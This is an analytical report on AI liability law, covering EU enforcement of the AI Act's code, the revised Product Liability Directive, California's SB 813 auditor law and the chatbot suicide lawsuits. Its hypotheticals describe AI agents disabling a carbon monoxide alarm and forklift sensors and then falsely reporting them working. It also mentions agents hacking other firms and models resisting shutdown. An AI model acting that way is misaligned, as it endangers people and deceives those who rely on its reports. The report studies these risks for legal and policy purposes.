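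The European Commission lists 21 companies that signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, claiming that the code restricts innovation, according to Newswav's *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code*. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list either. Non-signatories still have to obey the Act, and the Commission's *General FAQ* explains that they must demonstrate compliance by other means.

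### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information within a month of gaining its powers. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, but Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August.

Reports also differ on what the AI Office asked companies. Mondaq describes two sets of requests. The first covered safety, security and outside testing, and its recipients reportedly included developers of some of the most advanced models. The second went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports that more than 30 companies had answered questions about safety and security. Mondaq's version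 is more plausible because far fewer than 30 companies are thought to make models with systemic risk.

According to *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026), the Commission was also investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over hacking by their agents. No fine or order to withdraw a model appears to have followed by early December. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam told Help Net Security (*How to report an AI Act violation in the EU*, 2026) that he expected more corrective orders than major fines in the first year. He thought an order to stop using a system could hurt a company more than a fine.

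The AI Office has opened an anonymous channel for whistleblowers and another for companies that build products on someone else's model. Its public complaints tool does not cover the duties on general-purpose models, so an injured person could not use it to report that a developer had skipped its systemic-risk tests.

### Whether the code has changed developers' conduct

There is little evidence so far that the code has changed developers' safety frameworks. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) compares the frameworks of five developers with the code's measures. They overlap, but OpenAI issued its version in April 2025 and Anthropic in May, both before the final code came out. Meta issued its version four days after the code, which it refused to sign. xAI followed in August, but it had already promised a framework at an AI summit in Seoul in 2024.

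Google DeepMind's September 2025 update to its safety framework is the best candidate for a change caused by the code. The update added harmful manipulation and expanded the framework's coverage of models that might stop their operators from directing, modifying or shutting them down. Both changes match risks that the code requires signatories to assess. But the company may have made them because of its own research, and the code's drafters had drawn on frameworks that developers had already published.

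Anthropic's behaviour is harder to reconcile with the code having a strong effect. Anthropic had signed the code, which allows a developer to proceed only if the risks are acceptable and makes no exception for competition. Yet in February 2026 it dropped its own pledge to pause, citing its position relative to competitors. Anthropic may think the code's requirement gives it enough flexibility, because the company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk. Outsiders can't easily check this, since the full frameworks and model reports go to the AI Office and the public gets at most a summary.

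### The revised Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985. It applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026, while those placed on the market earlier stay under the old rules. A correction published in May 2026 settled the date, which many law firms' summaries give as "after 9 December".

The new directive defines software as a product. This includes cloud services, according to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026), and developers of AI systems count as manufacturers. Free and open-source software is exempt if nobody supplies it commercially. As under the old rules, liability is strict, but the injured person must show that the product was defective, meaning that it lacked the safety people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. When a court decides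 whether a product is defective, it must consider, among other things, the product's ability to keep learning after its release.

Only people can claim, and only for certain kinds of damage:

- death or injury, including medically recognised psychological harm;
- damage to property, unless its owner used it exclusively for professional purposes;
- destruction or corruption of data that the owner did not use for professional purposes.

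A claimant can recover lost wages and other financial losses that result from this damage, but the directive does not cover financial loss by itself. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), companies that sell agents under their own brand are strictly liable for harm to people but not for lost money. If a shopping agent spends a customer's savings on the wrong goods, she cannot recover the money under the directive. American negligence law has a similar gap.

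Most member states were late in transposing the directive. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026), published in early November, found that only Hungary and Croatia had finished. Twelve other states had started, and 13, including France and Spain, had reported no significant progress. Germany was well advanced (Legal 500, *Cross-border Class Actions, Collective Redress, And The New EU Product Liability Directive*, 2026). On 4 December Austria had no government bill before parliament (Januschewsky, *Neue Produkthaftung*, 2026), and Ireland had not published a draft (Matheson, *The New EU Product Liability Directive*, 2026).

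If a member state transposes the directive late, an injured person can't enforce it against a private company in the meantime. She has to rely on existing national law, which courts must interpret in line with the directive as far as the national law's wording allows. She might also sue the state for losses the delay caused her.

### A claim by an injured user

Suppose that in 2027 Ana, who lives in Zagreb, buys a new AI agent to manage the devices in her home. A Croatian start-up sells it under its own name, but it runs on a frontier developer's model. Ana tells the agent to stop her devices from waking her at night. It switches off the carbon monoxide alarm and tells her that the alarm is working. Her boiler then leaks carbon monoxide, and she spends a month in hospital.

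Ana can sue the start-up as the manufacturer and the developer as the maker of a defective component. She must prove that the agent was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it. Her hospital records prove the damage, but the companies hold the evidence about the agent. If she presents enough facts to make her claim plausible, the court must order the defendants to disclose relevant evidence, such as the agent's logs and the results of tests for deception. The court can protect trade secrets and must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate.

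The directive then lets the court presume that the agent was defective in any of four situations:

- a defendant fails to disclose the evidence;
- an obvious malfunction caused the damage during ordinary or foreseeable use;
- the product breached a mandatory safety requirement meant to protect against the risk of that damage;
- technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, and Ana shows that a defect is likely.

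Ana could argue that switching off a safety alarm is an obvious malfunction, though the companies might reply that the agent did what she asked. The agent's false statement about the alarm would be harder to defend. If she establishes the defect, the court also presumes causation, because poisoning is the kind of harm one would expect from a disabled alarm. The defendants can rebut any of these presumptions.

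The developer could also try to prove that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the state of scientific knowledge at the time of sale or while the developer still controlled the software. This resembles Weil's argument about negligence, but the directive's defence is narrower because what the developer knew or could afford to check is irrelevant. If researchers had published a test that revealed this kind of deception, the defence would fail even if the developer had never run the test. Member states can also restrict the defence.

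### Are systemic-risk duties product safety requirements?

If the disclosed documents show that the developer skipped the tests for deception, Ana would want the court to presume a defect. The code is voluntary, so breaching it is not enough by itself. She would have to show that the developer breached Article 55 of the AI Act and that Article 55 is a mandatory product safety requirement.

The Act supports Ana's argument because it is binding EU law and its definition of systemic risk expressly mentions public health and safety. Article 55 requires developers to assess and reduce such risks, including risks that arise during use. If the directive treats software as a product, a law that makes software safer looks like a product safety law. Courts might also favour this reading because it would help people who can't examine a model themselves.

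The developer would answer that the presumption applies when "the product" breaches a requirement, whereas Article 55 regulates what a company does, and a poorly tested model may still be safe. It would add that Article 55 concerns harm that can spread on a large scale, so the legislature did not intend it to protect one person from a faulty home agent. It could also point out that the Act distinguishes general-purpose models from the AI systems built on them, and that Ana bought a system.

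No court has decided the question, but the developer has the better argument in Ana's case. Her argument would be much stronger if the same model had disabled alarms in thousands of homes, because that is closer to the harm Article 55 addresses. Even if she loses on this point, the skipped tests could matter as evidence. Under the directive, courts must consider all the circumstances, and a developer that never tested for deception will struggle to show that its model was safe. The code also helps claimants by requiring signatories to keep descriptions of their tests and safeguards for at least ten years after a model's release. The directive gives most claimants ten years to sue.

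### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 to help people who have to prove fault, as in a negligence claim. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. If a claimant showed that a defendant had broken a legal duty meant to prevent the damage, the court could have presumed that this breach led to the system's harmful output, as long as the link was reasonably likely. For systems outside the high-risk category, the presumption would have applied only where causation was excessively difficult to prove.

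The proposed AI Liability Directive would have covered businesses as well as individuals, and any type of damage for which national law allows compensation. If a company's AI payment agent sent €200,000 to a fraudster, the company could not claim for the loss under the Product Liability Directive. It might have been able to under the AI Liability Directive, in a country whose law compensates for such losses.

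The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025, saying it foresaw no agreement. Stanciuc describes the withdrawal as part of a drive to simplify EU law and make the bloc more competitive. The debate revived after AI agents hacked other organisations in 2026. In October Alex Agius Saliba, a Socialist member of the European Parliament, called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Green member, compared AI to an exploding phone charger and asked for a liability law that also covers testing and development. Arba Kokalari, of the centre-right, replied that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook, parts of which are not yet in force.

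Enforcing the AI Act in full would still give someone like Ana no damages, so Kokalari's reply does not address compensation. But the revised Product Liability Directive will already cover an agent that burns down a house, which weakens the comparison with a phone charger. The clearest gaps concern businesses, purely financial losses, and models that cause harm before their release. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Brando Benifei, another Socialist member, discusses the further problem of how to divide responsibility among the companies that build and use an AI system.

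Italy has adopted its own rules on harm caused by AI systems. Mondaq's *Italy's Evolving AI Framework* describes a decree, in force since 30 September 2026, that provides for disclosure of evidence and a rebuttable presumption of causation. The decree also lets the injured person claim directly against the responsible party's liability insurer. That could help if the responsible party is insolvent, and it gives insurers in Italy a reason to ask how their policyholders use AI.

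## California SB 813 and the value of an audit in court

Italy's decree presumes causation in favour of the injured person, whereas California's SB 813 was first meant to help companies. State senator Jerry McNerney proposed in March 2025 that a company should have a complete defence against most injury lawsuits if a private certifier had approved its AI system. This was a strong *safe harbour*, a rule that protects a company from some or all liability if it meets a stated standard. Legislators removed the defence before the bill became law. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reports that Governor Newsom signed the bill and a companion law on AI auditors on 9 September 2026. The final version only makes an audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit.

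### The bargain behind the bill

Supporters of private certification argue that legislators and agencies know less about frontier models than the companies that build them, and that a rule written for this year's models may not suit next year's. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark proposed that governments decide what level of safety they want and license private regulators to achieve it. Developers would have to buy oversight from one of these regulators, and the regulators would compete to find better and cheaper methods.

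Participation in Dean Ball's framework for private governance is voluntary, but a developer that earned a certificate would gain protection from tort claims over its customers' misuse of its models. Fathom, a nonprofit, turned Ball's idea into model legislation and sponsored SB 813. Academics and civil society experts who backed the bill told the Senate Judiciary Committee that independent experts could write strong safety standards without holding back innovation. Fathom had its own interest in the bill. It told the committee that it was one of only a handful of organisations qualified to become certifiers.

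In the March 2025 version, the attorney general would have designated the certifiers, and each certifier would have written its own plan for judging AI systems. The attorney general could have approved or rejected a plan but not modified it. Each plan had to address dangers including cyberattacks, "malign persuasion", and models that act autonomously or get out of their developer's servers. The certifier would also have checked that developers exercised "heightened care". A private body would therefore have written an alignment requirement, and a company that met it would have received legal protection.

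### One claim under four versions

Suppose Dana, a delivery driver, is unloading at a warehouse in Fresno where an AI agent directs the forklifts. To move goods faster, the agent switches off the forklifts' proximity sensors and falsely reports that they are working. A forklift hits Dana and breaks her leg. A certifier had approved the agent a year earlier. Since then, an engineer at the developer had warned in a memo that the agent sometimes disabled safety equipment, and the engineer's managers had postponed the fix.

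Dana sues the developer for negligence. The table shows how each version of SB 813 would have divided the burden of proof.

| Version | Effect of certification or an audit | Who must prove what |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Affirmative defence | The developer proves that the agent had a valid certificate on the day of the accident. Dana then loses unless she proves intentional misconduct. |
| Amendments agreed in April 2025 | Rebuttable presumption of reasonable care | The developer proves that the agent had a certificate. Dana must produce evidence that the developer was careless. |
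| June 2026 | No special effect | Dana proves carelessness. The developer can offer the certificate as evidence under the ordinary rules. |
| Signed in September 2026 | "Relevant to, but not conclusive of" the lawsuit | Dana proves carelessness. The developer can offer a qualifying audit as evidence, and the jury decides how much it counts. |

An *affirmative defence* defeats a claim even if the plaintiff proves everything she alleges. Under the first version, the memo would have been almost useless to Dana, because it shows that the managers were careless but not that they meant to hurt anyone. Suing the warehouse company instead would not have helped, because any defendant could raise the defence. The Senate committee gave a similar example, in which a company puts certified driving software into its vehicles despite noticing serious safety problems, and one of the vehicles kills a pedestrian.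 Neither the company nor the software's developer would have been liable to the pedestrian's family.

The committee's main objection was that immunity removes the reason to stay careful. A certified developer would have little to gain from looking for dangers beyond what the certificate required. A company using the system would have a reason not to look, because anything it found might later help prove that it caused harm intentionally. Supporters could answer that certifiers would demand more care than negligence law does and would have to withdraw certificates from systems that no longer met their requirements. But a certifier can act only on failures it learns about. In Dana's case, the careless decision came after certification, and the certifier would probably have learned of the memo only if the developer disclosed it.

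McNerney agreed to replace the defence with a presumption, which would have protected developers much less than it might seem. A plaintiff in a negligence case already has to prove carelessness. Under the committee's draft, she could overcome the presumption with any admissible evidence that the court found contrary to it, such as the memo. The presumption would mainly have hurt plaintiffs without such a document, who might otherwise ask a jury to infer carelessness from the accident. It would have done little against a product liability claim, which doesn't require proof of carelessness. It also protected only developers, so Dana could have sued the warehouse company as usual.

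The Consumer Attorneys of California, a group of plaintiffs' lawyers, had opposed the bill's original defence. They told the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection that courts can already consider whether a company followed industry standards, so a company could cite a rigorous certificate in its favour without a special defence. The June 2026 version of the bill, which the committee analysed, left the use of certificates in court to those ordinary rules.

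### What the final clause adds

The final wording, in section 8898.4 of the act as reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), applies to lawsuits over harm from developing, modifying or using an AI system. In a summary on Mondaq, a law firm calls the wording's exact meaning unclear but suggests that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor. That reading is possible, but the clause only makes the fact of an audit relevant, without specifying which side benefits. California courts generally admit relevant evidence anyway, so the clause mostly prevents a plaintiff from arguing that the jury should not hear about the audit at all.

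The clause is also loosely drafted. The audit must follow "a standard identified under this chapter", but the act requires the state to set criteria for auditors, not safety standards for AI systems. The June version would have had a seven-member commission write such standards, but legislators dropped the commission. Courts may have to decide whether an existing technical standard counts as "identified" if the state considered it when setting its criteria. The clause also does not require a designated auditor to carry out the audit or the company to pass it.

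An audit could therefore help Dana. If the auditor had reported that the agent disabled safety equipment, her lawyer could use the report to show that the developer knew, because the act does not make audit findings confidential in court. A company with good results would want an audit on the record, but one that expected bad results might prefer not to commission one. Ramakrishnan identified the same problem with testing in general.

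The reward for an audit has shrunk, as an example with invented figures illustrates. Suppose a developer expects to pay $50 million a year in injury claims and an audit costs $3 million. With a complete defence, the audit could save the developer nearly $50 million. If the final clause reduced its payouts by 4%, the audit would save $2 million, less than it costs. The developer might still want an audit to reassure customers, investors or insurers, but protection in court alone would not justify the expense.

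Under another part of section 8898.4, the act does not create liability "solely for failure to comply with a standard". Dana could not win just by showing that the agent fell short of a recognised standard on safety controls. She could probably still offer that failure as evidence of carelessness, because "solely" does not rule out a claim that also relies on other facts.

### Who may audit

The act defines an *independent verification organisation* (IVO) as an AI auditor that the state has designated as expert in assessing the risks of AI systems and in choosing how to assess them. California's Government Operations Agency must write the designation criteria. It must consider whether an applicant has enough technical expertise on its staff, manages its conflicts of interest, and is free of control by the companies it assesses. Those companies may pay an IVO at market rates, but the payment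 can't depend on the result. The agency must also set procedures for suspending or removing an IVO, for example for misleading the agency or having poor cybersecurity.

No company has to hire an IVO or undergo an audit to develop or sell AI in California. The act doesn't mention deception or loss of control, so the alignment requirement in the first version is gone. An IVO could still test for both when assessing a system's risks.

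The companion law, AB 1405, regulates a wider group. It covers anyone who audits the internal controls that a company needs in order to comply with state law on AI, such as its procedures for following the safety framework that SB 53 requires. These audits examine the company's procedures and need not test how a model behaves. Mondaq describes the main rules:

- from 1 January 2029, nobody may offer or conduct such an audit without registering with the state;
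- auditors may not review their own earlier work or have interests likely to impair their objectivity;
- an auditor's employee who was responsible for the relevant work at the audited company must wait 12 months before auditing it;
- reports must describe any deficiencies, the measures to fix them and the limits of the audit, and auditors must keep them for at least ten years.

Auditors who break the rules can lose their registration, and the agency can refer them to the attorney general. Licensed accountants in good standing automatically satisfy some of the requirements.

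Newsom brought the deadlines forward on 18 September 2026. State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) requires the agency to publish the IVO criteria by 1 May 2027, eight months before the act's deadline. By 1 December 2027, the agency must also finish the preparatory work under AB 1405 and start on the next step, which Mondaq identifies as opening the auditor registry. Mondaq's summary also gives 1 May for the registry in one place, apparently an error for the IVO deadline. The state has not yet published the criteria, so no developer can have changed its systems to satisfy a designated IVO.

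The trade groups that opposed SB 813 wanted California to use existing standards. TechNet, which represents technology companies, argued in 2025 that the state should build on bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization instead of creating its own. The California Chamber of Commerce said in 2026 that seven commissioners could not know enough about hospitals, banks, power grids and everywhere else companies use AI. The act gave both groups much of what they asked for. It has no commission, and it tells the agency to align its criteria with existing standards where practicable and to accept audits that companies have already commissioned for similar purposes. The agency's working groups must include engineers from competing AI companies.

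Those changes can't prevent other states from setting different rules for auditors, so an auditor could satisfy one state and not another. Illinois, which will require annual audits from 2028, tells auditors to follow generally accepted auditing standards. In a letter opposing AB 1405, the Chamber, TechNet and two other trade groups said AI auditing had no comprehensive standards and was "virtually non-existent" as a profession. The lack of a profession is a reason to go slowly with compulsory audits, but also a reason to have a registry like California's, which might help create one.

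### Auditors paid by the companies they check

Gabriel Weil, the legal scholar who favours strict liability, thinks the payment arrangement undermines the whole approach. He argues in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (2026) that an IVO that depends on developers for repeat business has a reason to be lenient, and that developers can shop around for the most lenient one. He compares IVOs to the credit-rating agencies, which rated securities for the banks that issued them and lost much of their credibility in the 2008 financial crisis. Weil wrote in July 2026 that SB 813 had failed, and he also criticised its liability shield. The version that became law has no shield, but it lets developers choose and pay their auditors.

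The rule against payment by results only partly addresses this. Suppose an IVO charges $1 million a year. It earns $5 million if it is lenient and keeps its client for five years, but only $1 million if it fails the client's model and loses the contract after a year. Leniency is then worth $4 million, even though no payment depends on a result. According to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, Rif Saurous of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, told a California Senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies.

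Supporters of IVOs reply that the state can withdraw an auditor's designation. Weil answers that the state would need enough expertise to second-guess technical judgements, and that the shortage of such expertise was the reason for using private auditors. His answer is strong but not decisive, because checking someone's work can be easier than doing it, and the state could retest a sample of audited models without designing every test itself.

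Supporters also cite Underwriters Laboratories, which has certified the safety of electrical goods for more than a century and takes its fees from manufacturers. Weil points out that it began in 1894 with the backing of fire insurers, who needed honest tests because they paid when buildings burned. Today a certified toaster mostly endangers the people who buy it, so manufacturers have a reason to want a mark that buyers trust. But much of the danger from frontier AI falls on outsiders such as Dana, who did not choose the warehouse's agent and could not demand a better one.

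Weil would require developers to carry liability insurance, so that the insurer that assesses the risk also pays when the assessment is wrong. Auditors under SB 813 risk their reputations and their designation, but none of their own capital. He accepts that the threat of losing either encourages some rigour, but expects developers' preference for lenient auditors to outweigh it. The comparison with rating agencies makes this plausible, though the AI auditing market is still too new to show whether strict auditors lose clients.

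### Towards compulsory audits

Other governments are trying variations on the same idea. According to Weil, Connecticut has created a pilot under which the state may approve up to five IVOs, whose certification would help a company in court without fully protecting it. That seems closer to SB 813's abandoned presumption than to its final clause. Virginia has told a state commission to study the model. In Congress, the FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to retain licensed IVOs. According to the Assembly committee, an earlier draft would have had the IVO judge twice a year whether a developer's safety framework was adequate and whether the developer was following it. Illinois's audits check only whether the developer is following its framework.

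California may soon make its own audits compulsory. Newsom's September order, which cited AI agents that had hacked other companies, also asked for recommendations by 16 November on four changes to state law:

- placing IVOs inside the large developers' laboratories to carry out periodic audits;
- having IVOs verify safety frameworks and risk assessments;
- requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models, which an IVO would test regularly;
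- adding more kinds of loss of control to the incidents that developers must report.

According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, the resulting report is dated the day of the deadline. Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced it two days later and named Hadfield as one of the four outside experts who advised on it. The report recommends that the state set baseline standards and that developers undergo independent testing during training, development and deployment. Licensed IVOs would turn the standards into tests and give regulators their unredacted findings. This is close to Hadfield and Clark's original proposal, in which developers had to buy oversight and received no legal protection for it.

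CalMatters reports that the experts also want the state to consider assigning auditors to developers. Assignment would remove the reward for leniency in the five-year example, because an auditor could not lose its client by being strict. It would not address Weil's other objection, because an assigned auditor would still pay nothing if it approved a dangerous model.

The recommendations have no legal force until the legislature acts on them. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on incident reporting and the power to shut models down, and Anthropic has welcomed the attention to independent evaluation. Requiring developers to be able to shut down their models would revive part of SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024. AI agents have since broken into other companies' systems, and those incidents probably explain his change of position better than experience with SB 813,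 which was nine days old when he signed the order.

Compulsory standards could also make a failed audit more useful in court to someone like Dana. If state law required developers to ensure that their agents leave safety equipment alone, a developer that ignored a failed audit would have breached a rule written by the state. Dana could then argue negligence per se with more confidence than under SB 53, which leaves developers to write their own frameworks. SB 813 has a clause against liability "solely" for missing a standard, and her chances would depend on whether legislators extended it to the new requirements.

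## The chatbot suicide lawsuits against Character.AI and OpenAI

Plaintiffs who sue an AI company today rarely have a state safety standard to cite. Families suing over suicides that followed long conversations with chatbots have instead relied on the companies' own behaviour rules, test results and release decisions. No jury appears to have decided a case argued this way yet. The best-known case against Character.AI settled, and the main cases against OpenAI had not reached trial by early December 2026.

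### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Character.AI is an app on which people chat with AI characters. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, became attached to one modelled on Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*, and he died by suicide in February 2024. According to Quimbee's case summary, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, he asked the character in their last conversation whether she wanted him to come home to her, and it replied yes. In October 2024 his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's developer, its two founders and Google, which had licensed the technology. Her claims included product liability, negligence, wrongful death, intentional infliction of emotional distress and breach of Florida's consumer protection law.

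Character Technologies asked the court to dismiss the case, mainly on First Amendment grounds. AEI's *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct* describes the precedents behind this argument, in which courts repeatedly dismissed negligence and product liability claims against media companies over speech that allegedly led a minor to suicide or homicide. The company also argued that its users had a right to receive what the characters wrote, and that product liability law did not apply because the app was a service.

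On 21 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let all of Garcia's claims proceed except the one for emotional distress. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as the lack of age checks, but not for claims about ideas expressed in the chats. The Free Speech Center reports that she was "not prepared" to hold that the chatbot's output is speech "at this stage", but that she let the company invoke its users' right to receive it.

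Outside groups disagreed over whether chatbot output counts as speech. TLPC, a technology law clinic at the University of Colorado, argued that a language model's output lacks the human intent that makes something speech. The free speech organisation FIRE wanted an immediate appeal, to which a defendant in federal court has no automatic right at that point. FIRE's *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) called AI an integral tool for communication and the creation of knowledge. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms. No appeals court reviewed Conway's ruling, which other judges may follow or ignore.

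### Raine v. OpenAI and the suits that followed

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, began using ChatGPT regularly for schoolwork in September 2024 and died by suicide on 11 April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. In their *First Amended Complaint*, filed two months later, they allege that the chatbot became his closest confidant, gave him technical information about suicide methods, urged him to hide his intentions from his family and offered to draft a suicide note. They claim strict liability and negligence, each for defective design and failure to warn, along with unfair competition and wrongful death. In a separate claim, they seek damages for what Adam himself suffered.

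OpenAI denies responsibility. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* quotes the company's formal answer, which attributes any harm at least partly to Adam's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT. OpenAI also said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had had suicidal thoughts for years before using it.

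Two legal groups filed seven more suits against OpenAI in California on 6 November 2025. Families of people who had died by suicide brought four, and the other three plaintiffs blamed ChatGPT for their own delusions and other psychological harm. The San Francisco Superior Court now handles these suits together with *Raine* and four others, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026).

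The four November death suits allege negligence per se, citing the section of California's penal code that makes it a crime to deliberately aid or encourage a suicide. That section is not specific to AI. One suit also cites manslaughter. If a court accepted this argument, the resulting duty would be close to the one Ramakrishnan proposes, which also borrows from criminal law. The word "deliberately" is an obstacle, because the plaintiffs would have to connect the chatbot's replies to the intention of somebody at OpenAI.

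No ruling on the merits or trial date appears to have been announced in the coordinated cases by early December 2026. Tech Justice Law (2026), one of the groups behind the November filings, announced three more lawsuits in October, including one over the death of a 15-year-old.

### Company documents as evidence of reasonable care

The Raines argue that a reasonable company would have written consistent safety rules, tested the model thoroughly before release, ended conversations about self-harm automatically, and included age verification and parental controls. They support this proposed alignment requirement mostly with OpenAI's own records.

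The Raines' main evidence is the *Model Spec*, the document in which OpenAI sets out how its models should behave. OpenAI's 2022 guidelines required the model to refuse requests for content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts acts of self-harm". In May 2024, five days before releasing GPT-4o, OpenAI replaced them with the Model Spec, which instructed the model to give distressed users space to feel heard, point them to crisis resources, and not "change or quit the conversation". In February 2025, OpenAI moved self-harm from its list of disallowed content to a section on taking extra care in risky situations. The Raines say OpenAI deliberately weakened its self-harm rules to keep users engaged.

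That reading is open to challenge. The 2022 wording covered content that promotes or depicts self-harm, not every mention of suicide, and a flat refusal could leave a desperate person with nobody to talk to. The February version also said that the model "must not encourage or enable self-harm". But that sentence gives the Raines a second argument. If the chats went as they allege, the model broke OpenAI's own rule, and the family need not show that the rule was bad. A jury may find a violation of the rule easier to judge than what the rule should have been.

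The plaintiffs also argue that OpenAI knew how to build a firm refusal, because ChatGPT refused requests for the full text of copyrighted books. The Raines allege that OpenAI's moderation software flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, but never ended a conversation. These allegations matter because a plaintiff in a design case usually wants to show that a safer design was practicable. The parents of Bowen Wan, an engineer with epilepsy who died after allegedly following ChatGPT's plan to stop her medication, compare medical advice with copyright in a suit filed in October 2026. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* explains that the Model Spec let users override its guidance on medical advice but not its rule on copyrighted text.

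OpenAI published the test results in August 2025, in a report released with its later model GPT-5. GPT-4o had scored 100% on handling requests for self-harm instructions when testers sent one message at a time, but 73.5% in tests with several rounds of conversation. The Raines infer that OpenAI had tested the model almost entirely on isolated prompts, though people use it for long conversations. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Sued Over ChatGPT’s Role in California Teen’s Suicide* (2025) reports that on the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long interactions.

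OpenAI published the lower score four months after Adam's death, so the large gap between the scores doesn't prove what the company knew when it released GPT-4o. The two tests also used different prompts, and harder questions may explain some of the gap. The Raines' better argument is that longer test conversations were an obvious and cheap precaution, which would count against OpenAI under the Hand formula.

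The Raines allege that Altman moved the launch to 13 May 2024, one day before a Google event, and overruled staff who wanted more time for testing. Citing press reports, they say OpenAI compressed months of planned safety evaluation into a week. They quote an employee who said the company planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to launch. A rushed schedule could persuade a jury that OpenAI was careless, but the family must still show that slower testing would have found this problem and led the company to fix it.

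Plaintiffs can demand internal documents once a case gets past a motion to dismiss, so a company that stopped publishing its behaviour rules would be less protected than it might hope. Secrecy could still make people less likely to sue, since they would have to file without having seen the rules.

### The remaining legal hurdles

*Causation.* In California, plaintiffs must show that the product was a substantial factor in the death, but not that it was the only cause. Courts have traditionally treated suicide as an independent act that breaks the chain of causation, with exceptions that depend partly on whether the defendant could foresee it. Adam wrote to ChatGPT that he had been suicidal since he was about 11, which supports OpenAI's claim that the danger predated ChatGPT but also gave OpenAI's systems a warning that he was at risk. Juries can also divide fault, so if one set damages at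 $10 million and attributed 30% of the fault to a user's misuse, the company would owe $7 million. Since January 2026, a California law, AB 316, has barred defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously, but they can still dispute causation and fault.

Section 230, part of a 1996 federal law, protects online services from liability for information that somebody else provides. Social media companies have used it to defeat many suits. OpenAI invoked it in *Raine*, but the defence looks weak because ChatGPT composes its own replies. Character Technologies did not use it in its motion to dismiss *Garcia*.

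Plaintiffs try to avoid a First Amendment defence by attacking a product's design. Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation* describes how this worked against Meta and YouTube. In June 2026 a California judge upheld a verdict for a minor because the First Amendment cases Meta cited did not address harm from a platform's design features. Meta expects an appeals court to overturn the ruling. Design is harder to separate from speech in a chatbot. Age checks and memory switched on by default are design features, but the Raines' most serious allegations concern what ChatGPT wrote.

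Conway's answer in Garcia has not settled for other courts whether software is a product. Field (2026) reports in *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* that OpenAI asked a Florida federal court in October to dismiss three suits over a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI argued that ChatGPT can't be a product and that chatbots aren't liable for the criminal use of factual information. If courts agree that ChatGPT can't be a product, plaintiffs can still sue for negligence but not under strict liability.

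*Contract terms.* OpenAI's terms require users under 18 to have a parent's permission, forbid using ChatGPT for self-harm and limit the company's liability. OpenAI relied on these terms in its answer to the Raines' lawsuit. They are probably its weakest defence in that case, because California generally lets minors cancel contracts and does not let sellers use contract terms to avoid strict liability for injuries. The terms could matter more in negligence suits brought by adults.

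The AI LEAD Act, a federal bill that Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would settle the last two questions. It would classify AI systems as products and create a federal product liability claim that individuals, state attorneys general and the US attorney general could bring. It would also void contract terms that waive users' rights or unreasonably limit a developer's liability. Plaintiffs would still have to prove causation, and Congress can't remove a First Amendment defence by statute. The bill does not appear to have passed either chamber as of early December 2026, and it will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027.

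### Did the suits change the products?

Both companies changed their products soon after plaintiffs sued. The table sets those changes beside other events that might explain them.

| Date | Lawsuits, regulators and legislators | Product changes |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Garcia sues | Character.AI announces a suicide-prevention pop-up and tighter limits for minors |
| December 2024 | Two Texas families sue Character.AI | Character.AI announces a separate model for teenagers and plans parental controls |
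| August 2025 | The Raines sue (26th) | OpenAI adds reminders to take breaks, three weeks before the suit |
| September 2025 | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) questions seven companies about chatbots and children (11th); Garcia and Adam's father testify to the Senate (16th) | OpenAI announces parental controls (2nd) and age prediction (16th), and launches the controls (29th) |
| October 2025 | California enacts a companion chatbot law, SB 243 (13th); senators propose banning AI companions for minors (28th) | Character.AI says it will end open-ended chats for under-18s (29th) |
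| November 2025 | Seven more suits against OpenAI; New York's law on AI companions takes effect | Character.AI's ban takes effect |
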